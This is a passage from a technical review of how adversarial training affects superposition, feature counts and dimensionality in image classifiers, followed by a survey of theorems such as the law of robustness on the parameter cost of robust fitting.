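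The toy networks covered nearly the whole range of sparsity, though, and a high correlation over a wide range doesn't guarantee that F can detect a 20% difference between two similar classifiers. They were also small. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and many rare. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The plain design that Bereska and colleagues used was not tested, but if it has the same weakness, F could miss gains or losses among rare features.

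SAEs also learn different features when they start from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 directions, trained on the same layer of a language model, shared only 30% of their features. This is probably a smaller problem here, because the plain SAE design was more stable than newer ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also found that the features that recur between runs carry most of the useful signal. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns, so a count that weights features by their activity should give them less weight.

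The scale of the activations is a bigger concern, because it changes how much the SAE's penalty matters. If a layer's activations double, the squared error quadruples but the penalty doubles, so a penalty weight λ of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.05 would at the original scale.

Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, rescale activations to a standard average length so that the penalty is comparable across models of different sizes. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends that comparisons record how researchers normalised the activations.

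Bereska and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for every classifier and describe no rescaling of the activations. They had tested four values of λ on a network that computed parities, reporting whether a chosen group of four bits contained an odd number of ones. F levelled off as the SAE grew when λ was 0.1, but it kept growing when λ was 0.01, a sign that the penalty was too weak. A λ of 0.1 therefore leaves little margin before the penalty becomes too weak. If widening or adversarial training enlarges a layer's activations, the same λ becomes a relatively weaker penalty, and F could rise without any change in the features. Repeating the measurements on rescaled activations would show whether this happened.

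The SAE's size also limits how much F can increase. An SAE with four directions per neuron cannot give an F above 4N in a layer of N neurons, so a layer whose F quadrupled must have started at N or below, with no superposition on this measure. This supports the idea that ResNet-18's late layers had spare capacity. But a layer that starts at 3N can gain at most a third, and narrow layers are the most likely to start high, so the limit may have hidden some gains in narrow networks.

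### Does the ratio of capacity to difficulty decide the direction?

Bereska and colleagues did not express task difficulty and network capacity on a common scale, so they could not calculate the ratio between them for any network.

The number of hidden units per class does not predict which networks lose features and which gain them. The paper describes single-layer MLPs with 8 or 32 hidden units as losing features regardless of the number of classes, and those with 128 or 512 as gaining them. A 32-unit network with two classes therefore lost features with 16 units per class, while a 128-unit network with ten classes gained them with about 13. Ten classes may well be less than five times as hard as two, but an explanation based on task difficulty would then need another measure of difficulty, chosen before anyone looks at the feature counts.

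The three-layer MLP has 128 units in its first layer, the same as the 128-unit single-layer network, and more parameters in total. Yet it seems to have lost features on ten-class tasks, most of all in that first layer, which is its widest. Neither layer width nor parameter count explains this, and Bereska and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for the differences between layers.

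Comparisons between datasets can't establish whether the capacity explanation is right, because the network changes along with the task. CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST, but ResNet-18 showed the largest expansion. The capacity explanation can account for this because ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the three-layer MLP. But if ResNet-18 had lost features, the loss could have been attributed to the harder task under the same explanation. Experiments that change only one of these factors at a time give stronger evidence, and their trends are in the predicted directions.

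The inverted U may even fit the explanation, if a larger attack budget makes the task harder. A network could have enough capacity to add features at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.3. In that case, the measure of difficulty should include the budget, and fitting one straight line across budgets mixes the two regimes.

One could build a common scale by finding the narrowest network that reaches a chosen accuracy under attack on each task, then expressing every other width as a multiple of that one. This would also help test another explanation for why narrow networks lose features. An eight-unit network trained at ε = 0.3 may have failed to learn the task, and a network that has learned little needs few features. Bereska and colleagues do not discuss accuracy at each width, so this remains possible. In wide networks, some of the added features may come from memorised training images rather than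 from defence.

### Dropout as a comparison

Dropout disturbs a network by setting a random fraction of a layer's neurons to zero during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) explain why this favors redundancy. If each layer drops a fraction D of its neurons and the network has no backup copies, the share of information that survives n layers is (1 − D)ⁿ. With error correction, the network can keep a share of about 1 − D throughout. At 20% dropout over four layers, about 41% of the information survives without backup copies, while about 80% can survive with error correction.

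Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition, even though redundancy means that each feature involves more neurons and each neuron responds to more features. They trained MLPs with 16 to 128 hidden units on the parity task, at dropout rates from 0 to 90%. F fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%, and most sharply in the narrow networks. They propose that backup copies of features take up room, so the network loses its less important features.

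Accuracy fell too, which could by itself explain a loss of features. The blog post *superposition and dropout* avoids this problem by comparing toy networks at equal performance. A network without dropout, stopped when it performed only as well as one with dropout, still had much more superposition. With five features and two neurons, the networks with dropout never arranged the features in a pentagon and got no further than antipodal pairs. But when features were usually present and differed in importance, dropout led the network to weakly represent some minor features it would otherwise have ignored.

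In the parity experiments, extra width reduced the loss of features, but Bereska and colleagues report no gain at any width. Spare capacity alone evidently doesn't make a network add features whenever training disturbs it. It also didn't stop adversarial training from removing the weak features in Elimadi's toy networks. The gains under adversarial training probably have an additional cause, such as robust features becoming worth computing once attacks make fragile ones unreliable. However, the parity task is a weak test of this because it has only a few useful features, so a wide network may have had nothing left to add. Applying dropout to the wide MNIST classifiers that gained features under adversarial training would be a fairer comparison.

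## One architecture, several measures, opposite answers

When Bereska and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks, it lost features in its early layers and gained them in its late ones. Other researchers measured robust ResNets in different ways and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Gorton and Lewis inferred that robust networks have less superposition, while Ramesh and colleagues found that they use more dimensions. In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) reported that robust training methods lowered "effective dimensionality" by 19% to 31%. Differences in what each measure counts explain much of the conflict, but not all of it.

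### Sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis took networks that another team trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks, with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and fitted SAEs to the outputs of their four stages. The main comparison used TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on total activity. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest directions for each activation pattern and sets the rest to zero, so every network gets the same number of directions. With k at 8, 16 or 32, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations beforehand, so differences in scale, which could distort Bereska and colleagues' feature counts, probably don't explain the result.

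The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Those are the widths of ResNet-50, a larger network, while a standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. The comparison between budgets is valid either way, but it is unclear how wide these networks were.

Gorton and Lewis argue that better reconstruction means less superposition, because a layer with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, more of them are active on a typical input, and heavy overlap makes the SAE confuse one with another. They had no hypothesis for anything else that could lower the error, but there are other possible causes. A TopK SAE's error, for example, depends heavily on how many features are active at once, and this can change independently of superposition.

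Suppose a layer has 512 features and 512 neurons, with one neuron for each feature, so there is no superposition. If 64 equally strong, independent features are active on each input, an SAE that can use only 32 directions per input misses about half of the signal. Suppose another layer packs 2,000 features into 512 neurons, but only eight are active at a time. An SAE with 4,096 directions has enough for every feature and can reconstruct almost everything. The second layer has nearly four times as many features per neuron, yet its reconstruction error is much smaller.

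Adversarial training could plausibly have this kind of effect, for example by suppressing weak, fragile features that were previously active on many images. Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images, and a network that discards detail leaves less for an SAE to reconstruct. A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that the SAE found the right features. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs reconstructed most of the variation but missed most of the features. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that a few directions summarise a robust network's activations better, but weaker evidence about superposition.

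Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. In the first layer, PGD raised it from 36 to 40. This would be expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features, with the errors building up from layer to layer. But an SAE trained on ordinary activations may need more features to approximate any unfamiliar pattern. Moving the activations the same distance in random directions would show how much of the increase is due to unfamiliarity.

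### Twelve components or 143

Ramesh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the 512-dimensional last hidden layer of ResNet-18, 12 components accounted for 95% of the variance after standard training on CIFAR-10, and 143 after adversarial training. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that a robust network uses more of its "parameter space", in line with the argument by Mądry and colleagues that robustness requires capacity. That goes too far, because the components are directions in activation space, and the number in use doesn't change how many weights the layer has.

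Twelve is very small for such a wide layer, but it is close to what neural collapse would produce. If training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, the last hidden layer's representations of each class shrink towards a single point. The points for different classes move as far apart as they can, forming a simplex. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two points, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees, and the ten points span only nine dimensions.

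The 95% count is very sensitive to how complete this collapse is. Suppose the ten class points span nine dimensions and the variation within classes spreads evenly over the other 503. If variation within classes makes up 4% of the total, nine components are enough. If it makes up 10%, the first nine components cover only 90%, and covering another 5% takes about 252 more. The count rises from 9 to about 261 even though the clusters are only somewhat looser.

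The participation ratio is a smoother measure of dimension. With λᵢ as the variance along component i, it is

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

In the same example, it rises only from 9.8 to 11.1. A jump from 12 components to 143 could therefore come from a modest change in the representation.

### Does robust training prevent neural collapse?

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 and another image classifier, VGG, for 400 epochs (passes through the training data). After standard training, the clean training images collapsed, but an attack could move an image from its own class's point to near another class's point. After adversarial training with PGD, the training images still collapsed. Clean and attacked images shared the same simplex, with the attacked ones scattered more widely around each point.

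A related method called TRADES apparently does. It trains the network to classify clean images and adds a penalty when its predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image differ:

loss on clean image + β · (difference between the two predictions)

Su and colleagues trained their TRADES networks with β set to 6. These networks also fitted the training data, but the remaining variation within classes was roughly ten times larger than after adversarial training, and no simplex formed. Robustness therefore does not require collapse.

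Ramesh and colleagues report training their robust network with TRADES, so the choice of method may explain much of the jump from 12 to 143. The standard network's 12 isn't universal either. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that classes shrink to points in networks that end in at least two linear layers, if the training error is low and those layers are roughly balanced. But *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 and a language model on four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training.

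Earlier measurements cast doubt on whether 143 is typical. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, also trained ResNet-18s and counted components in the same layer, but they used test images and a threshold of 99%. Their own defence, feature desensitization, trains a second network to distinguish clean representations from attacked ones, and trains the classifier to make the two indistinguishable.

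| Components for 99% of variance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9 | 70 | 376 |
| Adversarial training | 9 | 75 | 440 |
| TRADES | 14 | 70 | 339 |
| Feature desensitization | 9 | 12 | 304 |

The difference in thresholds can't explain why the two papers disagree. Reaching 99% takes at least as many components as reaching 95%, so the TRADES network in the table needed at most 70 components to reach 95% on CIFAR-10, less than half of 143.

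The choice of images may explain part of the disagreement. Su and colleagues found collapse on training images but not on test images. Ramesh and colleagues probably used training images, because their plots of the last hidden layer show the 10,000 easiest and the 10,000 hardest images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. On training images, a standard network may have collapsed while a TRADES network has not, which would create a large gap between them. On test images, neither collapses and the gap can be small.

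This explains the low figure of 12 but not the high figure of 143, because representations of test images should, if anything, be more scattered than those of training images. Bashivan and colleagues added a layer that normalises the representation, which may have changed how the variance was distributed. Counting components for the same networks on both sets of images would help settle the question.

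In the meantime, the table suggests that adversarial training has a small effect on linear dimension, with a rise of 7% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on CIFAR-100. Bashivan and colleagues did not repeat many of their experiments, so even these differences may be noise. (The figures for feature desensitization are also uncertain, since the text of the paper gives 6, 9 and 76.)

The table also shows that networks can be about equally robust with very different numbers of dimensions. Against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 36% accurate with 75 components. Feature desensitization needed only about a dozen components, and its two versions were 34% and 37% accurate. *Parseval Networks* (2017) reports an even wider gap in dimensions between two methods that both made fully connected networks more robust. With weight decay and data augmentation,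 the data used 0.4% of the available dimensions in the upper layers. With the paper's own method, which keeps weight matrices close to orthogonal so that layers don't amplify perturbations, the data used 81% and 56% in the same layers.

### Dimensions of the weights

Khachaturov and Mullins did not measure activations. Their effective dimensionality comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change:

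N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

Here each λᵢ is the curvature along one direction in the space of the network's weights, and z is a positive constant. A direction with curvature far above z adds almost 1 to the sum, and a flat direction adds almost nothing. The sum is roughly the number of weight directions that the data determine.

If three directions have curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.1 and z is 1, N_eff is 1.5. Halving every curvature lowers it to about 1.21, a drop of 19%. This calculation doesn't use the number of features in a layer. We can even change N_eff without changing the network's behaviour. If we double the weights and biases that feed a ReLU layer and halve the weights that leave it, the network computes the same function, but the loss becomes four times flatter along the incoming weights and four times more curved along the outgoing ones.

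The percentage reductions that Khachaturov and Mullins report are for adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. The average reduction was 24.0% for ResNet-18, and 23.2% and 19.1% for two wider ResNets. With extra training data, the reductions were 29.3%, 30.4% and 31.3%. Because this method aims for weights around which the loss is flat, it should lower a measure of curvature almost by design. Networks with ordinary adversarial training also nearly always had lower values than those with standard training, but the 19% to 31% range doesn't apply to them.

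Khachaturov and Mullins found that networks with lower N_eff generally kept more of their accuracy under attack, though ResNets on ImageNet were among the exceptions. They measured this by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, which favors networks that have lost clean accuracy. A network that falls from 60% to 45% scores 0.75, while one that falls from 90% to 60% scores 0.67. Larger networks also tended to have lower N_eff, another sign that N_eff isn't a count of what a network represents.

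One can also measure the weight matrices directly by their effective rank, the number of directions they use to a significant degree. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites work by Langenberg and colleagues in which adversarial training made weight matrices sparser and lower in rank. In its own experiments, though, networks with higher effective rank withstood random noise better. It concludes that the relation between rank and robustness depends on the context.

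### Which difference explains the conflict?

The choice of measure best explains the opposite answers. A network can have less superposition and use more linear dimensions, because features spread over more dimensions overlap less. Suppose a standard network has 36 equally used features in 12 dimensions and its robust counterpart has 143 in 143. The standard network has three features for every dimension it uses, while the robust network has no superposition despite having more features. Gorton and Lewis would be right about this pair, and so would Ramesh and colleagues. Bereska and colleagues' ψ would instead indicate more superposition in the robust network, rising from 0.07 to 0.28, because it divides the number of features by the full layer width of 512.

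Some evidence suggests that features can interfere more with each other when a representation's linear dimension falls. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. Each representation had 384 dimensions throughout, but fewer principal components accounted for its variance as weight decay increased. As the number of components fell, attacks showed more of the pattern expected from overlapping features.

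The number of classes could plausibly explain why Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet result differs from the gains that Bereska and colleagues found in ResNet-18's late layers. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so if the capacity explanation is right, the same architecture could lose features on ImageNet and gain them on CIFAR-10. But the two groups also used different attacks and SAEs, and neither applied its measure to the other's networks.

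Bashivan and colleagues' table is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since the architecture stays the same while the number of classes rises from 10 to 100. Adversarial training increased linear dimension by 7% with 10 classes and by 17% with 100, contrary to the capacity explanation. TRADES caused no change with 10 classes and a 10% loss with 100, which fits the explanation. Both results are weak evidence, because linear dimensions aren't features.

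The choice of layer also matters, since Bereska and colleagues found both losses and gains within one network. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), dimensionality in the early layers of ResNets predicted vulnerability to worst-case attacks. Ramesh and colleagues looked only at the last hidden layer, where a ResNet has already averaged each feature over all positions in the image. Gorton and Lewis studied the stages before that averaging, but their result also covers the late stages, so the conflict can't be resolved simply by assigning losses to early layers and gains to late ones.

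The norm of the attack is probably less important. Su and colleagues also tested ℓ2 attacks and again found collapse after adversarial training but not after TRADES. The strength of the attack may matter more. The largest budget in the ImageNet experiment, an ℓ2 budget of 5, would change each pixel value by only about 3.3/255 if spread evenly over a full-sized image, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows 8/255 for every value. By this standard, the ImageNet networks faced weaker attacks, as well as a harder task.

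### Can people read robust networks more easily?

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an image until a network represented it the same way as another photograph. The result looked like that photograph when the network was robust, but usually didn't when the network was standard. Gorton and Lewis suggest that robust networks are easier to interpret because, without superposition, a neuron can respond to a single thing.

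The matching images have a simpler explanation. By design, small changes to the pixels can't move a robust network's representation very far, so matching the representation of another photograph takes visible changes, regardless of how many features the network has.

Other early studies also used "simple" to mean something other than the number of features. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, found that fewer pixels received substantial credit for a robust network's decisions. That makes an explanation shorter, but a few pixels can still activate many features. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The Shape and Simplicity Biases of Adversarially Robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found that neurons in robust networks responded to smoother patterns and to fewer kinds of input. These neurons also detected colours and textures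 more often and objects less often. A neuron that responds to one shade of green is easy to describe, but it is less useful for understanding how the network recognises a frog.

ResNet-18 also gained features in its late layers, where one would look for recognisable objects. This is a further reason to doubt that having fewer features makes them more legible. Legibility may depend more on what the features respond to than on how many there are. None of these studies had people judge the legibility of features in the same layers where researchers had counted them, so the relation between number and legibility remains untested.

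*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) connects human perception with a different kind of dimension, that of the set of all images a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Salvatore and colleagues sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident enough. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the samples had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of a class had a ratio of about 10. If a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any image is likely to be close to it, so an attacker needs to change the image only slightly.

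Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional class regions. Even the most robust networks had dimensions far from those of natural images, and their samples began to match human perception only in their lowest-dimensional classes. This is evidence that some kind of simplicity goes with legibility, but the simplicity is in the set of images a network accepts, not in its internal features. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a 90% confidence threshold selects routine images for a standard network and extreme ones for a robust network. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about ordinary test images, while robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident about images they classify correctly. This mismatch could account for some of the difference in dimension.

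## Theorems on how much capacity robustness costs

Mądry and colleagues supported their argument that robustness requires capacity with a two-dimensional sketch and some experiments. Others have since proved versions of it, most of which give a minimum number of parameters for fitting data robustly. These theorems are not about the number of features, so they bear on the capacity explanation only indirectly, but they show what a network with too few parameters or too little width cannot do.

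### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the steepest slope anywhere in the function it computes. Suppose a network outputs +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the sign of the output decides the class. An attacker who starts from an output of +1 has to move the input by at least 1/L to change the class, so a small L guarantees some robustness. A network with a large L isn't necessarily easy to attack, because the steep part may be far from any real image.

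Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models with p parameters that fit n training points in d dimensions. They proved that, with high probability, every model that fits the points below the noise level satisfies

L ≥ √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithmic factors

The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible predictor makes some error. A model can get below that error, the noise level, only by fitting accidents of the training labels. The theorem also assumes that the parameters are of limited size and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function without steep slopes takes nearly the same value on almost all of them:

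P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

Here c is a constant. The higher the dimension, the more tightly the values cluster around their average. Random points on a sphere and Gaussian data scaled to a length of about 1 both satisfy this condition. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The MNIST training set has n = 60,000 images of d = 784 pixels. If we ignore the constants, a model with one parameter per image (p = n) has an L of at least √784 = 28. On inputs of length 1, its smoothness then guarantees protection only against changes shorter than 1/28, or about 0.036. To bring the bound down to 1, the model needs p = nd, or about 47 million parameters. Just fitting the labels takes roughly n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

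The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1, and consider one fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L. To fit the data, f must equal +1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the others. Its average over all possible inputs is at least 1 away from one of those two values. By isoperimetry, the probability that f is that far from its average on a given input is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. This has to happen on about n/2 independent inputs, so the probability that f fits the whole training set is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

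If a family contains N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most

N · exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². Although a network's parameters vary continuously, a fine grid of parameter settings approximates every network in the family, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is about p. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law. The proof uses parameters only to count functions and doesn't depend on what those functions compute in their hidden layers.

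The bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a model that places a bump around each training point, whose height is the point's label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart for the bumps to be gentle, so L stays near 1. Storing n centres with d coordinates each, plus n labels, takes n(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first reduces the number of parameters, but it also brings the points closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper, by about as much as the bound requires.

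The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness, because one steep spot can make it large and doubling the classifier's scores doubles it without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their result in this form covers finite families of classifiers, with p standing for the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. It applies to classifiers whose training error is lower than the error that any classifier in the family could achieve on new data. Under isoperimetry, the average distance for such a classifier is at most about √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n and the dimension is high. With p = n on data the size of MNIST, that is again 1/28. This bound is better evidence of vulnerability than a large Lipschitz constant, because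 it concerns inputs on average. For networks with continuous parameters, they had to use a related measure based on the scores.

### Distillation and other possible escapes

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one that has already been trained. The small network can't gain the large one's robustness this way, because the law holds for every function the small architecture can express, regardless of how it was trained.

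A possible loophole is that the large network could also determine which connections the small one has, and that choice carries information too. Bubeck and Sellke therefore proved a version of the theorem for models in which only s of p possible parameters are non-zero. Choosing which ones adds about s · log p to log N, so the large network's size helps only logarithmically. For a model with 60,000 non-zero parameters to reach an L of about 1 on data the size of MNIST, log p would have to be about 784, which means the large network would need around 10³⁴⁰ parameters.

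The law applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level, so stopping training early, at that level, avoids it. This is relevant to robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training reduces robustness on new images.

The limit on the size of the parameters is also necessary in general. Without it, a single parameter can index an enormous list of functions, and Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that breaks the law in this way. Two-layer ReLU networks can't do this. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that, for random data, such a network with m hidden units has an L of at least √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, however large its weights are.

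### Fitting any labels robustly

Another line of work makes no assumptions about noise or isoperimetry and considers every possible dataset. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

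Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied datasets of n points that are more than 2δ apart and can have any labels. Some networks with a number of parameters proportional to n can fit every such dataset, and their VC dimension is at most about n log n. If a network must also be able to label everything within δ of each point correctly for every such dataset, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd, where d is the input dimension.

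The factor of d has a geometric explanation. Suppose two balls of radius δ have different labels and almost touch, and d points lie close to where they meet. By rotating the pair of balls about that spot, we can put any subset of the points in one ball and the rest in the other. A family that can label both balls correctly at every rotation can therefore label the d points in every possible way. With n balls in n/2 pairs placed far apart, the same argument applies to nd/2 points.

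A network's VC dimension is at most roughly its depth times its number of parameters. A shallow network therefore needs on the order of nd parameters, but a very deep one might need only about √(nd). For data the size of MNIST, that is 47 million parameters for a shallow network and about 6,900 for a very deep one.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how the number of parameters needed for robust memorisation depends on the strength of the attack. They measure strength by a ratio ρ between 0 and 1, which is the attack budget divided by half the smallest distance between two differently labelled points. Ordinary memorisation of n points in d dimensions takes about √n parameters, and they proved that robust memorisation takes no more than that, up to logarithmic factors, if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d). For data the size of MNIST, this limit is about one in eight million,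 so the result covers only extremely weak attacks.

For stronger attacks, the known bounds are far apart. At ρ = 0.5 on the same scale, the lower bound is around 150,000 parameters and the upper bound is around 2.3 billion, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Kim and colleagues also proved a bound on width, which relates more directly to representations. For some datasets, the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² · min(n − 1, d) units. To see where this bound comes from, consider d + 1 training points, with one at the origin and one at distance 1 along each of the d axes. The point at the origin has one label, and the others have the other label. An ordinary network needs only one hidden unit, which adds up the coordinates.

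The attacker can now move each point by ρ/2. A first layer with m units responds to at most m independent directions in the input, and changes orthogonal to them don't affect its activations. For at least one of the d axes, the point's component in the span of those directions has length at most √(m/d). If that length is below ρ, the attacker can move this point and the origin until they produce identical activations, and no later layer can distinguish them. So m must be at least ρ²d.

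With d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, the layer needs at least 196 units for the network to be robust on this dataset, and those units must respond to at least 196 independent directions. Robustness must therefore make this layer richer by linear dimension, raising it from one to at least 196. This supports Ramesh and colleagues' idea that robust networks use more dimensions, but only for the first layer and a dataset that suits the argument.

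### When the robust rule is harder than the ordinary one

A good classifier may not work by memorising its training data. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks in which a simple rule classifies new inputs accurately but every robust rule is more complicated.

In one of these tasks, the label is +1 or −1, and each of many measurements equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite otherwise. With 100,000 measurements, their sum is about 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a typical fluctuation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change every measurement by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can reliably withstand this attack. A nonlinear classifier can, by rounding each measurement to +1 or −1 before adding them up. The rounding completely undoes the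 attack, so this classifier is as accurate as the plain sum is without an attack.

Rounding takes little computation, but in another of Nakkiran's tasks a robust classifier has to be vastly more complex than an ordinary one. The input is a string of bits and one additional number. The label is a complicated function g of the bits, and the number also encodes the label, but on a scale so small that the attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the number, while a robust one has to compute g, which takes exponential time if g is hard enough. Nakkiran concedes that such functions are unlikely to occur in nature, but points out that g only needs to be too hard for networks of a given size.

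Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, showed that something similar can happen even when a flat boundary separates the classes. In a simple example, the points form a flat grid with K positions in each of d − 1 directions, except that points in one class sit slightly above the grid's plane and points in the other sit slightly below it. The plane separates the classes perfectly, but an attacker can push every point back onto it, so a robust classifier has to determine each point's label from its position on the grid. If the labels are arbitrary, the classifier has to learn all Kᵈ⁻¹ of them separately.

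Li and colleagues concluded that low error on attacked test data can require a network whose size is exponential in the input dimension d, while about nd parameters are enough to classify n separated training points robustly. A network large enough to be perfectly robust on its training data can therefore be far too small to be robust on new data.

Real images probably lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Li and colleagues proved that for data on a surface of intrinsic dimension k, the size a classifier needs is exponential in k rather than d, apart from a logarithmic factor in the upper bound. With ten steps per direction, a ten-dimensional grid has ten billion positions, while a 784-dimensional one has 10⁷⁸⁴. Ten billion is still large, but the lower bound again depends on labels without any pattern. Neighbouring images of a digit nearly always have the same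 label, so a classifier doesn't have to learn each one separately.

### How far the theorems apply

Of the law's assumptions, isoperimetry affects the numbers most. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops it and proves that L is at least of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded space. With p = n, this lower bound on L is about 1 instead of 28, so on some data, about as many parameters as training points may be enough for a robust fit. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound under a weaker form of concentration, with an extra condition on capacity.

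Wu and colleagues also proved that L must be at least of order n^(1/d) for a model of any size, because many points in a bounded space have to lie close together. For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is about 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.01 in 784, so the bound matters mainly for large datasets of low dimension.

It is also unclear which dimension to use for real images. Bubeck and Sellke speculated that MNIST behaves as if it had 15 to 150 dimensions, which puts nd between one and ten million. This is roughly the size at which the digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues became robust. For ImageNet, they suggested that robust networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the largest robust networks had at the time. But they cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which existing networks already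 had. They used a higher figure because data in a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions. Still, the prediction depends too much on the choice of dimension to be a strong test of the law.

The law also requires noise in the labels. Without it, even a small family of functions may include a smooth one that fits the labels perfectly. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, extended the law to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. They add that today's large language models may not fit their training data as closely as the law requires. von Berg and colleagues argue that these models have the capacity to reach near-zero training loss. But the law depends on how closely a model actually fits its data, and a model that sees most of its text only once has little opportunity to fit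 the noise in it.

The trade-off can disappear if we measure smoothness or complexity differently. Bubeck and Sellke cite earlier work showing that a two-layer network can be as smooth as possible and as small as possible at once if its smoothness is measured by the Barron norm. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) measures complexity by how well a family of functions can match random labels. For deep networks with bounded weights, its lower bound on L shrinks exponentially with the number of layers and doesn't depend on width. If the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to at most 1, the bound for 60,000 points falls to about 1 at eight layers, ignoring constants. This leaves open whether eight narrow layers are enough.

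### From parameters to features

A minimum number of parameters doesn't determine how many features a network learns. In Nakkiran's task with many measurements, the robust classifier uses the same 100,000 measurements as the ordinary one and needs extra capacity only to read each one reliably. The bump model by Bubeck and Sellke uses its parameters to store the training set. One could count its bumps as 60,000 features, but each responds only to inputs near one training image.

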